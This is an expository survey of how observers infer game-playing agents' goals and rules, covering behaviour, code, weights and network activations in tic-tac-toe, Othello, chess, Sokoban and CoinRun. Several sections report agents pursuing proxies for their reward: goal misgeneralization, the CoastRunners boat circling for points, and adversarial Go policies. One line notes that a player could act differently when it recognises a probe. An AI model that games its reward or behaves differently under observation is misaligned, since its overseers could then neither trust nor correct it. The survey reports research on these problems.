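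Rahmani and colleagues measured the distance between the two programs' moves on a scale from 0 to 1, using games the learner had not seen. In poker, betting 90 chips when the hidden program bets 100 counts as a small distance, and folding as a large one. Each learner began with a simple program, and its score was the share of that program's distance it removed. The 12 models scored between 34% and 72%, with GPT-5 the highest.

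The researchers also tested four of the models without letting them write their own opponents. The table shows the average remaining distance, so lower is better.

| Model | With probes | Without probes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much. Differences of 0.01 could easily be noise, because most models had one run per program, and repeated runs gave quite different results for the same program in three of the five games. A better coding tool and more time to reason mattered more, reducing GPT-5.5's average distance from 0.15 to 0.08.

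Some models may have gained more than others because their probes were better. For BattleSnake, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that it would survive longer and reach more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing, which can reveal how the hidden program behaves when left alone but not how it responds to a threat.

Even an imperfect copy can be useful. Rahmani and colleagues asked language models to write programs that would beat the hidden programs. The models won more often with the reconstructed code than with only the rules, and most often with the true code. But the hidden programs did not adapt to their opponents or try to conceal their strategies. A player that recognized a probe could respond to it differently than it would to an ordinary opponent.

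### Predicting moves without naming an objective

GPT-5's account of the hidden BattleSnake program mentions food, unsafe squares and vertical moves, but not winning. The program itself may contain nothing about winning, even though the language model that wrote it was competing in a tournament. If so, a perfect copy would predict every move without giving the observer an objective, like a table that lists a good move for every position in tic-tac-toe.

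A reconstructed program may search for moves that increase its territory, while the hidden program follows simple rules that usually have the same effect. Rahmani and colleagues note that different programs can behave almost identically in a limited number of games. An objective in the reconstructed code is therefore still a guess about the original.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave out objectives. They treat many everyday actions as scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. An observer can predict whether a pedestrian will cross without knowing where the pedestrian is going.

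In a method called ROTE, a language model is given a few observed moves and writes many short Python programs that could explain them. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' theorem. It assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the move a program predicts and divides ε equally among the other moves, so that one unexpected move does not rule the program out. If there are six possible moves and ε is 0.1, the actual move has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicts it and 0.02 under a program that predicts another move. A single move can therefore change the odds between two programs by a factor of 45.

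Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out scripts in a grid world with walls and colored blocks. After seeing 20 moves, ROTE predicted what they would do next about as accurately as other people did. It was better than people at predicting repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, but worse at predicting someone who was patrolling the grid or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a separate test with computer-controlled players, ROTE's programs also predicted moves on a new map, though less accurately.

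ROTE's scripts don't describe what a person wants, but they can serve as rival explanations to a goal. Suppose a person has just put the last pink block in the corner, and the observer moves one of the blocks back out. Someone who wants the blocks in the corner should return it, while someone following a script that ends with the last block should stop. If the person returns it, the observer could explain this by adding a step to the script, and another after the next test. But a preference for short programs would soon favour the goal, because a short program that checks where the blocks are and plans a route explains the same behaviour without a growing list of exceptions.

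### Using two parts to find the third

An observer can also use what she knows about a player's goal to learn the rules of its game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the missing problem in a set of three.

| What is known | What can be inferred | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Rules and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
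| Goal and policy | Rules | The method of Richens and colleagues |

Here "rules" means only the transitions, including the probability of each result when a move involves chance. The method works on an agent that accepts goals as instructions. The observer offers it two goals and sees which it pursues.

For example, suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the observer doesn't know this figure. The agent can close the door and try again. The observer tells the agent to bet on whether ten presses of the button will open the door more than *r* times, signal its bet with its first action, and then press the button ten times. The agent succeeds if its bet is correct.

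If *r* is 6, a capable agent should choose the second bet, which succeeds 65% of the time. If *r* is 7, it should choose the first, which succeeds 62% of the time. An observer who sees the agent switch between 6 and 7 can conclude, without ever seeing the door open, that it opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses instead of ten, she could narrow this range to about one percentage point.

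Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for imperfect ones. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the observer's estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *n* is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best agent would. If *n* is also 100, the estimate for the door would still be within 0.09 of the true value.

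The limit is less useful for rare events. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, an estimate from the same agent is guaranteed only to be within 2 percentage points, so the observer might not learn that the transition is possible. A tester who relies on random games can similarly miss rules that rarely apply.

Agents that pursue only immediate results may reveal nothing about the game's rules. If the goal is to have the door open after the next action, an agent will press the button whether it works 51% or 99% of the time, as long as no other action is better. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such one-step goals cannot be used to bound the transition probabilities.

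They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's assumption about δ. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals.

### Where the assumptions matter in games

Several of the proof's other assumptions fit board games poorly. The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a player cannot take back a mark in tic-tac-toe. One solution is to count the start of a new game as another transition. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, use restarts this way to extend the result to environments the agent sees only partly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability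 and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers hidden information and extends the result to agents that can handle fewer goals.

The transition probabilities must also stay the same. In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment, so an opponent who learns during the tests would change the probabilities the observer is trying to measure.

The most restrictive requirement is that the agent accept many different goals. An observer needs several goals to determine the rules, just as she needs several environments to determine a reward. A language model can try to lose at chess if asked, but an ordinary chess program has no way to receive that request. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for agents that estimate the value of each move. If such agents train on enough different rewards, their estimates determine a unique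 model of the environment, but a program trained only to win at chess doesn't meet that condition either.

The method also does not reveal what the agent wants when nobody gives it a goal. To find out, the observer could first learn the transitions by giving the agent various goals, then let it play without instructions and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer its objective. This inference would still require assumptions about how the agent chooses its moves.

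Inferring the agent's objective would also require knowing what the agent believes about the rules. Aguilar Martín's planner lost games because its program treated every game that reached the move limit as a draw. A planner that knew the true rules but placed no value on winning by having more pieces would make exactly the same moves. So an observer who assumed the planner knew the rules would misread its objective, while one who assumed it wanted to win could discover its mistake about the rules.

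Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover an agent's beliefs if the observer assumes the agent acts competently according to its own model of the world. If the planner could accept new goals, the observer could ask it to win by having more pieces at the limit. A planner that had learned the rule could try to do this, but one that hadn't would find no way to succeed.

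## Reading the objective from the agent's code or weights

So far, the observer has not looked inside the agent. If she has its code or weights, she can search them for the win condition. Whether she finds one depends on how the agent chooses its moves, and three good tic-tac-toe players can do this in completely different ways.

### Three tic-tac-toe players

A search program works out what a position is worth to the player about to move:

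```
def value(board, player):
    if has_line(board, opponent(player)):
        return -1
    if is_full(board):
        return 0
    return max(-value(play(board, m, player), opponent(player))
               for m in blanks(board))
```

The function `has_line` checks the eight lines. If the opponent has just completed one, the position is worth −1, and if the board is full, it is worth 0. Otherwise, the program tries every move and keeps the best result. The win condition is therefore split between the list of lines and the −1. Changing the −1 to 1 makes the program play misère tic-tac-toe perfectly.

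Changing `max` to `min` as well would cancel the first change and restore the program's original moves. An observer could describe this version as trying to complete lines, or as trying to lose a game in which completing a line loses. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in behaviour, and reading the code doesn't remove it. But the observer can see that the program will complete its own lines under either description.

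An agent can play just as well by looking up its moves in a table that lists a good move for every position. Whoever computed the table needed the win condition, but the table doesn't have to contain it.

Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, described a third player, MENACE, a trial-and-error device first built from matchboxes and coloured beads. It has 304 boxes, one for each layout it can face, counting rotations and reflections as the same layout. Each colour of bead stands for a cell. On MENACE's turn, a human operator finds the box for the current layout, shakes it, and plays the cell matching the bead that rolls to the front.

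After a win, the operator puts back each bead MENACE used, plus three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator puts back each bead plus one more of the same colour, and after a loss, returns none of them. Winning moves become more likely, and according to Chalkdust's *Menace*, the machine eventually plays so well that its opponent can at best draw.

MENACE never detects a win. The operator looks at the board, decides who won and adds or removes beads. The boxes keep a trace of these decisions, but it is hard to read. If a box started with 4 green beads and now has 12, the gain of 8 could come from eight draws, two wins and two draws, or three wins and a loss. The bead counts show how well a move has turned out without showing which results the operator counted as good.

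One way to find where a player stores its win condition is to work out what would have to change for it to play the misère game.

| Player | Where the win condition is | How to switch to misère |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | In the list of lines and the −1 | Change one number |
| Table | In whatever computed the table | Compute the moves again |
| MENACE | In the operator's head | Reward different results and play many more games |

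### A poker program that needs interpreting

Even when a program has an explicit test, an observer has to know what its variables mean. Armstrong illustrates this by writing a program for Alice, the poker player who may want to win Bob's money or may want to lose to please him. It estimates her chance of winning as

*P* = *a*·*h*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*h*₂,

where *h*₁ depends on the cards, *h*₂ depends on how Bob is behaving, and *a* is the weight on the cards. If *P* is above 0.5, she calls Bob's bet, and otherwise she folds. A variant of the program reverses this test.

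Suppose the cards give her a 95% chance, but Bob looks so confident that *h*₂ is only 20%.

| Test | Only the cards count (*a* = 1) | Only Bob's behaviour counts (*a* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Call if *P* is above 0.5 | Calls, expecting to win | Folds, expecting to lose |
| Call if *P* is below 0.5 | Folds, expecting to win | Calls, expecting to lose |

The two programs that call are the pair compared earlier, one that seems to want to win and one that seems to want to lose. They would act differently in a hand where Alice's cards are good and Bob looks worried. Both estimates would then be high, and only the program that seems to want to win would call.

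The label on *h*₂ causes a harder problem. The code shows only that *h*₂ falls when Bob looks confident. If Alice thinks that Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, a low *h*₂ means she will probably win. The program that calls when *h*₂ is below 0.5 would then be trying to win. No hand can distinguish these two readings, because both describe the same program.

Armstrong interprets *h*₂ by looking at how it connects to everything else. If it learns from experience, and gives a lower number for Bob's confident look after he turns out to have had a good hand, that supports reading it as Alice's chance of winning. A version of *h*₂ that also took her cards into account and rose when they were better would support the same reading.

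But a program can also learn badly. Armstrong's example is Codenames, in which one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses which word it refers to. Bob says "aquatic" to indicate "dolphin", and Alice's program picks "New York". Each correction makes its model of how Bob connects words worse. One could say the program is trying to guess wrong, but Armstrong thinks we could still say it is trying to guess right and failing if the faulty part belongs to a larger model of Bob that the program uses whenever it deals with him. This seems reasonable, but it means the meaning of a variable depends on a rich set of connections, which a four-line program doesn't have.

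### One program on both sides of the board

A complete reading of the code may still leave out whose success the program pursues. Two agents with identical source code can have different utility functions, according to an argument with three premises:

1. A utility function gives a number to each state of the world.
2. An agent pursues a utility function if it pushes the world towards states with higher numbers.
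3. Two copies of a program whose goal is to gain resources, placed in the same world, push it towards different states, because each gathers resources for itself.

In a simple case, one copy of the search program plays X and another plays O. The first pushes the game towards three X's in a line and the second towards three O's.

One objection is that both copies have the same goal, "I win", and differ only in who "I" is. But "I win" doesn't assign a number to any state until someone specifies who "I" is, so it isn't a utility function in the sense of the first premise. If we instead defined a goal as a function of both the state and the player, the two copies would share a goal, and the disagreement would be about what "goal" means.

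The copies of the search program receive different input, including which side each one plays, so they are arguably not identical agents. The conclusion still holds, because an observer who has only the code doesn't have that input. The argument also doesn't depend on telling the program who it is. Two copies of a program that seeks its own reward signal pursue two different physical signals, even if the code uses the same name for both.

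An observer of a game can easily tell whom the program's objective refers to, because the win condition specifies who wins and she can usually see which side the program is playing. This is harder for an agent in an open environment, where "my resources" could mean those of the program, its copies or its owner.

### Scoring a goal against random play

The table and MENACE play well without containing a win condition, so an observer may prefer a definition of goals that depends only on what a player does. Vanessa Kosoy proposed such a measure, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* presents a simplified version. It scores a utility function by how unlikely a random policy would be to do as well:

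*g*(*π*, *U*) = −log₂ P(E[*U* | *π*′] ≥ E[*U* | *π*]).

Here *π* is the agent's policy, *π*′ is a policy drawn at random, and E[*U* | *π*] is a policy's average utility over the worlds the agent might be in. If one in eight random policies does at least as well as the agent, the score is 3 bits. Counting ties keeps the score finite for a perfect policy.

A utility function invented to reward exactly what the agent did would also score highly, so the proposal penalizes complexity:

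P(*U* | *π*) ∝ 2^(*g*(*π*, *U*) − *K*(*U*)),

where *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. Each extra bit of description has to earn at least one bit of score.

Suppose an observer tests the tic-tac-toe program that completes only three of the eight lines. She uses eight positions, one for each line. In each position, X has two marks in the line and can play in any of five empty cells, one of which completes the line. The program completes its three lines and plays elsewhere in the other five positions. The observer gives each candidate goal one point for every position in which the program plays as the goal requires, and measures the goal's length relative to "complete any line".

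| Candidate goal | Random policies that do at least as well | Score | Extra length | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete any line | 20% | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Complete those three lines | 0.8% | 7.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Make exactly those eight moves | 0.0003% | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0 |
| Avoid completing lines | 94% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

There are 56 ways to choose three lines out of eight, so naming the right three takes log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. Listing eight moves, each chosen from five options, takes 18.6 bits. This is exactly what the list gains, so the measure gives no credit for copying the program's behaviour into its goal.

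After eight positions, the broad goal scores better on this measure, which implies that the program is a weak player that misses most lines. If she adds a second position for each line and the program behaves the same way, the broad goal scores 3.6 bits and the narrow one scores 13.9, or 8.1 after the penalty, so the narrow goal becomes the better explanation. But the penalty depends on the language used to describe the goals, as it does for game rules. If the language had a short word for "through the centre", the narrow goal would become the better explanation after fewer positions.

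The measure also distinguishes seeking lines from avoiding them, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not. It can do so because it assumes that the agent does better than chance at what it wants, which is the same kind of assumption as a positive β.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* has a more ambitious aim, to find a person's values inside an AI system's model of the world. It lists several objections to its own plan. One is that chess programs, and even thermometers, might score higher than people and have simpler goals, so the system would need a reliable way to pick out the right person. The post proposes looking for agents that caused the system to exist. Another objection is that people may be too irrational for any simple utility function to fit. The post replies that imperfect people would get a lower score for the right goal, rather than a strange goal full of exceptions,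 but concedes that this needs testing.

An observer who already has the agent's code does not have to pick out the agent, but she still has to choose which worlds to average over. If she starts from the agent's current situation, the agent may be about to lose no matter what it does. If she favours simple worlds, success in unrealistically simple ones will dominate the score. No program can compute *K*(*U*) exactly for every utility function, so she would have to approximate it.

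### The rules inside an Othello network

The weights of a neural network don't come with names like `has_line`, so researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A probe may find rules, a plan or a goal, which are different things. In Sokoban, the rules include how a box moves when the player pushes it, a plan is a particular series of pushes, and the goal is to have the boxes on the targets.

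The best-known study of rules uses OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million parameters. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play, giving it only lists of moves and never the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the network's top prediction is legal in 99.94% of positions.

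Probes can recover the board from the network's activations, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the squares are labelled. *How High Is 0.6?* compared probes with a baseline that guesses each square from where players had placed discs, ignoring changes of colour. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, labelled squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy, no better than the baseline. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", its accuracy was 99%, well above the baseline. The network seems to represent the board from the point of view of the player to move.

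The result holds for more than one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and found similar board features in all of them.

Other researchers have found parts of the game's rules in a network's neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes individual neurons with short decision trees that test for patterns such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine". In one layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern made the network worse at recognising moves that were legal because of that pattern, and had a smaller effect on moves that were legal for another reason.

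Cao, Hindupur and Ba (November 2026) tested in *From States to Dynamics* whether the network also registers illegal moves. Their probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap anything, and moving out of turn. They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples, based on how much the activations change from one move to the next. When comparing an illegal move with a legal one, it scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, or about 75% with a better choice of features, compared with 50% by chance.

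None of this reveals an Othello player's objective. The player with more discs at the end wins, but the network's training data came from players who moved at random, and it didn't include results. A probe could probably work out who was ahead from the encoded board, just as a person could by counting discs, but that wouldn't mean the network was trying to get ahead.

Training on skilled games would supply evidence about winning, but it may teach the rules less well. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Vafa and colleagues in which a version trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board.

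### Plans in chess and Sokoban networks

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, learns by playing itself. Its network outputs a policy, which suggests moves, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the policy network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

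The value output is the closest thing in Leela's network to a learned win condition. An observer doesn't have to search for it, because the designers built it in and trained it on the results of games. As with MENACE, those results came from outside the agent. The output is still useful to an observer because it can conflict with the agent's moves.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network had the right move partway through its computation, then replaced it with a worse one. The right moves were mostly aggressive, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 97% of the puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the one after the policy's choice. The activations still contained future moves of the right solution, so the network had not simply failed to look ahead. When the researchers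 pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the network values safety as well as winning. Sandmann and colleagues call the choices a failure of the network, because its training target would have put almost all the weight on the right move. This establishes what the training rewarded, but not whether the preference for safety is part of the network's goal or a habit that interferes with it.

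Studies of a network that plays Sokoban give a more detailed picture of a plan. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than ones that received only the picture of the board. The researchers could also steer the agent by altering the encoded plan.

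*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Each step slightly reduces the reward, so an observer who scored these steps as moves in the game would count them as mistakes.

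In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to describe how the network builds the plan. Some groups of activations each correspond to one direction and are active on the squares where a box will move that way. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. The weights that extend a path encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of the rules. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path groups lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the 37 other groups.

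The researchers also believe that the path activations measure how good each push is. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, which spreads back along a path and removes it. When two paths compete, the stronger one wins. Of these studies of game-playing networks, this one comes closest to finding a goal that nobody built in.

The network's path activations do not match its training reward. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list the rewards: 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step. A path of 20 steps is therefore worth 1 point less than a path of 10, but the activations do not get weaker as a path gets longer. The network still usually takes the shorter path, because it joins up first. The researchers used this to make the network take the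 longer of two paths.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The evidence that the network plans is strong, but the evidence that it has a separate goal is weaker, because the same activations represent both the planned push and how good it is. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers themselves call this "sort of a value function".

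### Trying to change the goal

If a network stores its goal in one place, changing what is stored there should redirect the network, just as changing one number redirects the tic-tac-toe search program. *Searching for Goals* tried this on a network of about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters.

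The first attempt used probes on the network's activations to detect goals the agent might be pursuing at a given moment. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game screen and inventory. An agent's situation often makes its next sensible goal obvious, so the probes' accuracy was not evidence that the network represented goals. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

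In the second attempt, the researcher trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one for killing cows, then transferred only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy at the new task.

These weights may not contain the goal, because the retraining may have only strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow. *Searching for Goals* calls the evidence inconclusive and finds no sign of long-term planning towards a goal. Different rewards also seemed to involve different weights, so the agent has no single place where one could write in any goal. In this respect, it resembles MENACE more than the search program.

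Language models are easier to redirect because they accept goals in words. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of small programming tasks and looked for an internal state that forms before the action, lasts during it, and can lead to different methods in different settings. They found such a state in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier text.

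Reading these outputs just before the model started a task revealed what it was about to do more than 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++, with different code. This result is stronger than the one from Craftax because the copying changed what the model did and left the model to find a suitable way of doing it.

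The model doesn't seem to carry this state forward from word to word. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading its instructions, comparing them with what it has written, and working on whatever remains. If so, much of the goal is in the prompt, similar to how MENACE's win condition is in the operator. The experiment also concerns the next step of a task that a person specified, so it doesn't show what a model would pursue without instructions.

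A stated goal doesn't fully explain behaviour either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to walk to a goal square in a grid. Using probes, they found a rough internal map that included the agent and the goal. When the grid also contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have wanted the key or assumed that a key is usually needed, but we can't tell which from its moves alone.

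### What it takes to have a goal

Researchers who look inside networks often treat a goal as an internal structure that forms before an action and guides it. On this view, of the three tic-tac-toe players, only the search program clearly has the goal of making a line. The table and MENACE behave as if they had it, but they contain nothing that represents a line as a win.

Looking at a player's structure can reveal differences that never appear in ordinary play, which helps to predict what the player will do in new situations. If a game starts with an extra O already on the board, for example, the search program can still work out a move, but the table may have no entry for the position.

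Others hold that a goal is the best summary of what a system does. Dennett's view of goals is of this kind, as are the measures of MacDermott and colleagues and of Kosoy. On this view, if the three players make the same moves, they have the same goal. Its defenders can answer the example of the extra O by counting play from unusual positions as behaviour too. The program's internals would then help predict its behaviour, but they wouldn't be what makes the goal real. However, which goal a system has would depend on which situations and candidate goals the observer includes.

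Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their example, a mouse running towards some cheese could want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and an observer can always draw finer distinctions between its possible goals.

They also object to looking inside the agent. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, as the tic-tac-toe players do, so there may be no common structure to find. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may respond only to something yellow, and it finds cheese because the yellow things in its environment are cheese.

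Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, though they accept that the classifier may be at fault. That is quite plausible, because networks can compute the same function with very different weights, for example when their units are in a different order. This makes raw weights difficult to interpret. The Othello and Sokoban studies succeeded by using activations.

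Their argument about fine distinctions is stronger, and it applies to games too. But observers can still rule out many descriptions. If someone replaces the cheese with a yellow block and the mouse ignores it, the mouse was not simply after yellow things. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can be useful in the right setting, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations.

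The choice between these views can change an observer's answer even when she knows a great deal about the mechanism. The Sokoban network usually takes the shorter of two routes. This preference is part of its goal if a goal is the best summary of behaviour, but not if a goal is whatever the network uses internally to evaluate its plans, because nothing in the path activations penalizes length. For Rajcic and Søgaard, the answer would depend on what the observer wants to know. Someone who wants to predict the network's route can include a preference for short ones in its goal, but someone who plans to alter its weights needs to know that the preference comes from how the paths grow.

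## How recovered goals have differed from true ones in trained agents

The tic-tac-toe program that completes only central lines is hypothetical, but researchers have found similar gaps between goals and rewards in real agents. Sometimes an agent learns to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In other cases the agent does pursue its reward, but an observer misreads its goal because she is wrong about its skill, its rules or the actions available to it. The researchers usually knew the training reward, so they could check a guess about the agent's goal against that reward as well as the agent's moves.

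### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The coin is the only source of reward, so the rulebook payoff and the training reward are the same.

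An observer watching a trained agent play these levels would see it run, jump and touch the coin just before the level ended. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" predict the same moves, so watching more of this play would not change their relative odds. She would probably choose the coin, because people who know video games expect coins to be worth collecting.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on game levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than its training reward.

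A character that only runs to the right will still bump into many coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared how often their agent missed the coin with how often an agent would miss an invisible one. Their agent missed somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a little influence.

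Langosco and colleagues have some evidence that the agent isn't simply pursuing coins and often failing to detect them in unfamiliar places, an explanation that could also be offered for the invented program. Their agent includes a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even at the end, where it had always been during training.

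The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the end wall, which suggests the goal "reach the wall". To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped there, but this one ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. "Keep moving right" fits that behaviour better, so an observer who inferred the goal from the critic would also have been wrong.

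Agents in other games learned different substitutes for the reward:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

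Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. They compare how probable the observed behavior is for an agent pursuing some goal and for an agent following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-seeking, while one that got stuck when its starting position changed had a 6.7% probability. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

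More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in a new level. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

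Armstrong and colleagues, whose company developed a proprietary method for such cases, tried to correct the goal after training. Their program used new levels, without rewards, to produce two candidate goals, which amounted to getting the coin and getting to the right. It showed a person a picture of success under each, and the person chose the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals at once, without the person's answer, got it in 65.42%. One question was enough to identify the right goal, which the original levels had left ambiguous, but only because that goal was one of the two candidates.

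### The boat that did not finish the race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on the score, which they assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

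An observer who compared goals by the moves they predict would recover the training reward here. The boat times its circles to the targets, which makes sense if its goal is to score points but not if its goal is to finish. She would be wrong only if she assumed that the researchers had intended the same goal.

She would have more trouble if she began certain that the boat was racing, because she would mistake a skilled driver for a hopeless one. Experience with other racing games would encourage that assumption. OpenAI suggests that an agent might learn a "common sense" reward from many similar games, which would probably favour finishing the race. That might help someone choose a reward, but it would mislead someone trying to explain this boat's behaviour.

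In the new levels, the CoinRun agent does badly by its own training reward, whereas the boat does extremely well by its reward, which was the wrong one. The circling still leaves some doubt about the boat's learned goal, because the boat circled on the course where it had trained. If someone moved the targets out of the lagoon, a boat whose goal was points should follow them, while one that had only learned to circle there would stay.

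Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Potential-based shaping could not have changed the best policy, because without discounting its rewards add up to zero over any loop back to the same state. But if each target were worth 10 points, a loop through three targets would earn 30, and 34 loops would earn more than even a 1,000-point bonus for finishing.

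### Two ways to lose at Go

The Go program KataGo is much stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat it. These opponents could consult KataGo's network while they learned, but in matches they could only place stones or pass. They lost to human amateurs.

One of them exploited the way computers score the game. When two people have both passed, they agree on which stones are dead (those their owner could not save) and remove them before counting. Computer Go usually skips this step. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, every stone still on the board counts, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches none of the other player's stones.

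Suppose White surrounds an area of 21 points that contains one hopeless black stone and 20 empty points. Two people would remove the stone and give White all 21 points. Under the computer rules, Black gets 1 point for the stone and nobody gets the 20 empty points, because they touch both colours, so White's margin is 22 points smaller.

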